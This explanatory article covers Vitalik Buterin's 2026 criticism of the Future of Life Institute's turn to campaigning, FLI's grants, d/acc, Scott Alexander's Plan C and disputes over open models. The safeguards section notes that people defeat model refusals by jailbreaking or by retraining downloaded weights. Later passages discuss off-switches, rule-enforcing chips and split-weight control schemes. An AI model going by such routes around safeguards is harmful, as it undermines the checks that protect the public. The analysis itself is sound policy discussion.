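On March 13, 2026, Buterin criticised FLI's turn to campaigning in a long post on X. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*, which reproduces the opening of his statement, reports that he wanted to correct the record because posts online often mentioned his donation and connected him to FLI's policy work. MEXC reports that he had already raised his concerns with FLI several times.

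### What Buterin said about FLI

Buterin wrote that in 2021 FLI showed him a "comprehensive roadmap" for reducing the major existential risks, including those from biotechnology, nuclear weapons and AI. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* quotes the passage. The plan also included work for peace and "pro-epistemics" projects, which help people find out what is true when others are trying to mislead them. He says FLI later made an "internal pivot" to cultural and political action as its main method. According to him, FLI's reason is that AGI is approaching fast and FLI has to act aggressively to counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies.

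Buterin thinks that well-funded, coordinated political action can easily have unintended results, such as a backlash or a solution that is "both authoritarian and fragile". He also points out that governments usually exempt their own security agencies when they restrict a dangerous technology, and that these agencies may be a source of the danger. His example is leaks from government laboratories that study pathogens.

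The objection about exemptions is a serious one for FLI. If the US capped training runs for companies but exempted the Pentagon, the country's most secretive developer could continue, and China would have little reason to stop. A cap that also covered militaries would face the familiar problem of inspecting military data centres.

Buterin also praised some of FLI's recent work, including its research on how to keep AI from concentrating power. He was "heartened" by the Pro-Human AI Declaration because it brings together people of different politics, religions and countries. The declaration is a form of cultural and political campaigning, so he seems to object less to campaigning than to campaigns for restrictions that a few powerful bodies would control.

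FLI did not immediately reply to questions from CoinDesk, the cryptocurrency news site whose article MEXC republished.

### Whether FLI changed its purpose

FLI's early grants match the plan that Buterin describes. They paid for research on nuclear winter, a new director for the Cambridge centre on existential risk, and a biodiversity project. The $8.3 million for Tegmark's news foundation involved a conflict of interest, but the plan makes that funding easier to defend. FLI gave the first part of the money for "improved truth-finding tools", which is close to what Buterin means by pro-epistemics, and it had apparently told him that it meant to fund work of this kind.

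The pattern had changed by 2025. None of the identified grants from 2025 and 2026 went to risks outside AI. Most of the money FLI recorded as grants in 2025 is unaccounted for, so it may have funded some nuclear or biological work that year. But FLI's accounts clearly show that its campaigning grew, with six times as much spent on marketing and communications in 2025 as in 2023.

The change was more gradual than "pivot" suggests. FLI opened its Brussels office within months of the gift and was already lobbying in 2021. It later changed how much it spent on persuasion and what it asked for, which went from rules for developers to a prohibition on superintelligence.

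The size of the gift may also explain some of the change. The grant programme that FLI announced in 2021 was worth about as much as Buterin's highest estimate of what the tokens would bring in. FLI ended up with about twenty times that amount, so the original plan offered limited guidance on how to spend it.

FLI could fairly say that it changed its method and kept its purpose. A cancer charity that moves money from laboratory research to an anti-smoking campaign is still fighting cancer. But a donor who chose the charity for its research would have good reason to feel let down, and Buterin's complaint is similar.

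### What a donor may expect

The Future of Life Institute calls the gift "large and unconditional". Under American law, a charity can generally spend an unrestricted gift on any of its charitable purposes, and the donor cannot take the money back if the charity changes its strategy. Buterin could have reserved part of the gift for nuclear and biological risks, or paid it in instalments and stopped if he disliked the results.

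Buterin had little time to work out detailed conditions for the gift, because he expected the price of SHIB to collapse and was hurrying to get rid of his tokens. He phoned his stepmother in Canada and asked her to read out a 78-digit number from a paper in his closet, apparently part of the key to his wallet. Detailed conditions would also have seemed excessive for a gift he expected to bring in much less than it did.

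A donor who sets no conditions can still expect a charity to describe its plans honestly, stay within its mission and account for the money. There is no sign that FLI misled Buterin about its plans in 2021, and its later work falls within its mission. Its accounting is easier to fault, because FLI left the transfers to Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation out of its 2022 annual report. A donor would want to know about those transfers whatever he thought of FLI's politics.

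FLI could also reasonably have consulted Buterin before it changed course, without letting him decide. Giving him a veto would have taken away some of the independence that his gift provided. That independence lets FLI oppose AI companies, and also lets it go against Buterin's own wishes. In his post, Buterin wished FLI well and urged it to be careful, but did not try to take control of the money.

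### Safeguards that people can remove

Buterin's main example of a fragile solution is FLI's approach to biosafety. He says this has primarily been to put guards into AI models and the machines that make DNA to order, so that both refuse dangerous requests. People can get round a model's guards by "jailbreaking" it, or wording a request so that the model answers anyway. They can also retrain the model, which is easiest if they have downloaded its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

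Buterin fears that once such safeguards fail, their supporters may first want to ban open models, because anyone can retrain them. They may then decide to help one "good-guy AI company" dominate the world and keep everyone else from catching up. He warns that such a policy would turn the rest of the world into an enemy.

FLI is unlikely to take the last of these steps, since it wants its own fellows to give away half their pay if they join a company like Anthropic. The first is more plausible, because in 2025 FLI asked the US government for export controls on advanced AI models, and a developer can hardly obey such controls while letting anyone in the world download its model.

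Guards can be useful even if people sometimes defeat them. Someone who tricks a chatbot into describing a dangerous virus still has to obtain the DNA, and a separate check by the manufacturer might stop the order. FLI has also helped fund work on the weakness Buterin describes, through its grant to the Center for AI Safety for research on safeguards that users cannot easily remove. None of FLI's identified grants funds guards on DNA machines, so Buterin was presumably thinking of its policy work.

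### Buterin's alternative, d/acc

Buterin calls his own approach "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. He wants people to build technologies that protect against attack and to publish the designs, so that everyone can use them and nobody can control them.

Buterin's priorities include air filters, early detection of pandemics and secure computer hardware. He recently allocated about $40 million to such goals, much of it to secure hardware, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy While Defending His $500M* (2026). That is less than a tenth of what FLI raised from his tokens.

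Air filters show the appeal of the idea because they remove a virus from a room regardless of who made the virus or how they learned to, so a government does not need to identify the attacker in advance or watch what people ask chatbots. But if each infected person would normally infect three others, filters alone would have to prevent more than two-thirds of infections before cases started to fall. Fitting them in enough buildings would take years, and they do little against a disease that spreads by touch. Weaker filters would still slow an outbreak and give people time to develop a vaccine.

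D/acc is harder to apply to AGI because a system much more capable than people might find new kinds of attack faster than anyone could build defences. FLI wants a prohibition because it doubts that people could control such a system. Buterin also takes this danger seriously. Bitcoinist reports that, in his essay on d/acc, he thought superintelligence might arrive in as little as five years and wanted strong liability rules and regulatory safeguards as well as defensive technology. Aguirre also favours strict liability, so he and Buterin disagree less about regulation in general than the post on X might suggest.

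FLI and Buterin have both put money into hardware, but Buterin wants computers that protect their owners from intruders, while FLI funded chips that would make their owners follow agreed rules. Engineers might use similar methods for both, such as parts that reveal tampering, but the chips FLI funded may lock out the owner. Buterin's worry about authoritarian solutions clearly applies to such chips. Aguirre's proposal for licences that need signatures from several parties partly addresses this worry, because no single government could then switch the chips off or keep them running.

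### Scott Alexander's Plan C

Buterin wrote at greater length about racing in *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 28, 2026), a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the view that people who think their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should leave at once and explain their fears to the public and to governments.

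Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, compares two broad plans. Plan A is a worldwide pause on AI development, ideally lasting decades. Plan C is for a world in which nobody manages to arrange such a pause and the race goes on. It works roughly like this:

1. The companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. On the brink of superintelligence, they stop together for as long as their lead allows. With a lead of six months, they have about six months.
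3. They use that time to study alignment with the help of their most advanced systems.
4. They release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned, just before a less careful company overtakes them.

Alexander calls this a dangerous plan and thinks Plan A gives people the best chance of survival. He objects that supporters of SURA would throw away the fallback for at most a tiny increase in the chance of a pause.

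FLI's policies fit Plan A, but one of them hinders Plan C. Alexander wants the careful companies to have the best possible alignment teams so that they use their lead well, but FLI's fellowship condition discourages young safety researchers from joining those teams. If a pause is achievable, the condition does little harm and may put some pressure on the companies. If the race continues, it could leave the leading laboratories with fewer people who know how to make their systems safe.

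### Buterin's case against a trusted leader

Buterin objects to Plan C partly on moral grounds. He applies a principle he learned from Alexander's older essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. He thinks Plan C fails this test because almost any company can believe it is the careful one. He also thinks the plan is in practice the same as openly nationalist calls for America to win, even though its supporters are more thoughtful. He holds these views with what he calls medium confidence.

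If several laboratories followed Plan C, each might see faster work by the others as a threat, even if all of them said they were protecting the public, and the result would be another race. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) also reports Buterin's doubts about the plan's assumptions. The plan's supporters assume that people can align a very powerful system and separate what makes it capable from what makes it safe, and that the leader can keep control under intense pressure.

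Buterin's argument works well against a company that claims a right to lead, but it is less convincing as advice to an employee who expects the race to go on whatever she does. If only careful people follow the moral rule and leave, the careless ones will build the technology. Alexander wants to keep a fallback because some companies will not follow the rule, and Buterin's principle does not change that.

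How much power a developer gains from leading in AI depends on how fast AI improves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes a podcast on global problems, Buterin said that if all AI systems grow exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same. If the growth rate keeps increasing, the ratio rises. In the worst case, one developer makes a sudden breakthrough and uses it to find every other improvement before anyone else.

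In a simple model of this effect, one company's system starts 10% more capable than its rival's, and each system's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its capability, so capability x grows at a rate of kx², where k is a constant. When the rival's system is five times as capable as it was at the start, the leader's is 83% more capable than the rival's. When the rival's system is ten times as capable as it was at the start, the leader's is eleven times as capable as the rival's.

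The rival stays the same number of months behind throughout this growth. A six-month lead that means little today could therefore give a company enormous power later. This makes the last months before superintelligence valuable for Plan C, because a company could do a lot of research in them. It also gives Buterin good reason to fear whoever leads then.

### Agreement with FLI on racing, disagreement on open models

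FLI and Buterin both reject relying on the most responsible company to reach superintelligence first. Tegmark has criticised people who want to race to superintelligence "safely", and Buterin's essay is largely directed at the same group. Both also worry that a few people would end up in control. Buterin adds that the leading laboratories' plans for sharing AI wealth focus on their own countries and would give most people elsewhere no enforceable claim to it.

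Buterin and FLI differ most on open models. Buterin sympathises with laboratories in China and elsewhere that publish their models' weights. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his view that open models reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people access to defensive tools. FLI doubts that open release does much to spread power and fears that it would spread dangerous systems. It has also asked for mandatory off-switches, which conflict with open release because nobody can switch off every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

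This disagreement would affect any agreement with China. Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, and Buterin thinks outsiders should not condemn them all under one label. A treaty based on FLI's position would probably stop these companies from publishing their most powerful systems. American companies that already keep their weights secret would give up much less, so China could reasonably ask for something in return.

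Both sides want international oversight. Buterin suggested a "transparent sandbox", in which several jurisdictions would each physically hold part of a model's weights, so that no organisation had the complete set. This resembles Aguirre's proposal for licences requiring several signatures, since each participant would have a veto. But the licences could prevent a company from training a dangerous system, whereas splitting up the weights only limits who can use a system that already exists.

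The sandbox is also incompatible with open release, because nobody can divide up a model that anyone can download. Buterin may intend it mainly for people who fear superintelligence and open models more than he does. His outline for the essay includes a part on how he would approach AI safety if he held those views.

### Politico and the $665 million

Other critics had questioned FLI's wealth before Buterin did. Politico investigated FLI's "$665m" fund in March 2024, and critics accused FLI of steering governments towards remote dangers.

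The headline figure was the booked value of the tokens. FLI raised much less by selling them and had since moved most of the proceeds to other organizations. Its reported lobbying spending from 2021 to 2024 totals about $1.2 million, less than 0.2% of the headline figure, but FLI also has influence through its letters, films and grants. Although the figure overstates what FLI can spend, it may still give a fair idea of how unusual FLI's position is among nonprofits working on AI policy.

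FLI had answered a similar charge after its pause letter by pointing to its work on the EU's AI Act, and its later grants on children's use of AI, jobs and corporate lobbying strengthen that answer. But its technical fellowships exclude much ordinary safety research, and legislators have limited time for AI, so work on superintelligence leaves them less time for problems such as discrimination by software that screens job applicants.

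The word "remote" is also less accurate now. Buterin notes that people were dealing with chatbots in 2024, and that by 2026 AI was proving the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Very capable AI is now much harder to dismiss as a distraction, though that does not make FLI's remedy right.

### The claim of a single donor network

In 2026 pro-industry groups claimed that FLI belongs to one coordinated network of donors and that the network's policies would make America lose to China.

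Nearly all of FLI's income comes through Lightcone from Buterin's gift, which does not support the idea that such a network funds FLI. Buterin now criticises how FLI uses the money. FLI describes its 2025 fundraising as "limited". Open Philanthropy, the funder people most often associate with AI safety, gave FLI less than $2.4 million between 2015 and 2020, or about 0.5% of what FLI raised from Buterin's tokens.

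The accusation has more merit if it concerns shared people and recipients. Tallinn is connected to both FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz have supported some of the same people and groups as FLI. These funders know one another, exchange advice and sometimes pay for the same work.

They do not share one policy, though. Open Philanthropy worried as early as 2015 that work on AI safety might encourage bad regulation. FLI gave nothing to the three campaigns for a halt that Tallinn funded in 2023, and it refuses donations from Anthropic, which many people concerned about AI safety regard as the best of the leading companies. In the dispute over Plan C, people in these circles also disagree on the central question of whether careful companies should race. Donor-advised funds could conceal some joint projects, but the money in them is money FLI gave away,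 so it is weak evidence of who funds FLI.

Whether FLI's policies would make America lose to China depends on what China does. Under Aguirre's plan, the US could lift its pause if other countries refused to join. An agreement that both countries could verify would not give either one the lead. The accusation is stronger against a ban that the US adopted alone, because Chinese companies could keep working on superintelligence after American ones had stopped. The Statement on Superintelligence does not make American restraint depend on China's, and most of FLI's campaigning is aimed at Americans, so this could happen if the campaigns succeeded and diplomacy failed. Tegmark's argument about a suicide race will not reassure a voter who expects the winner to keep control of superintelligence.
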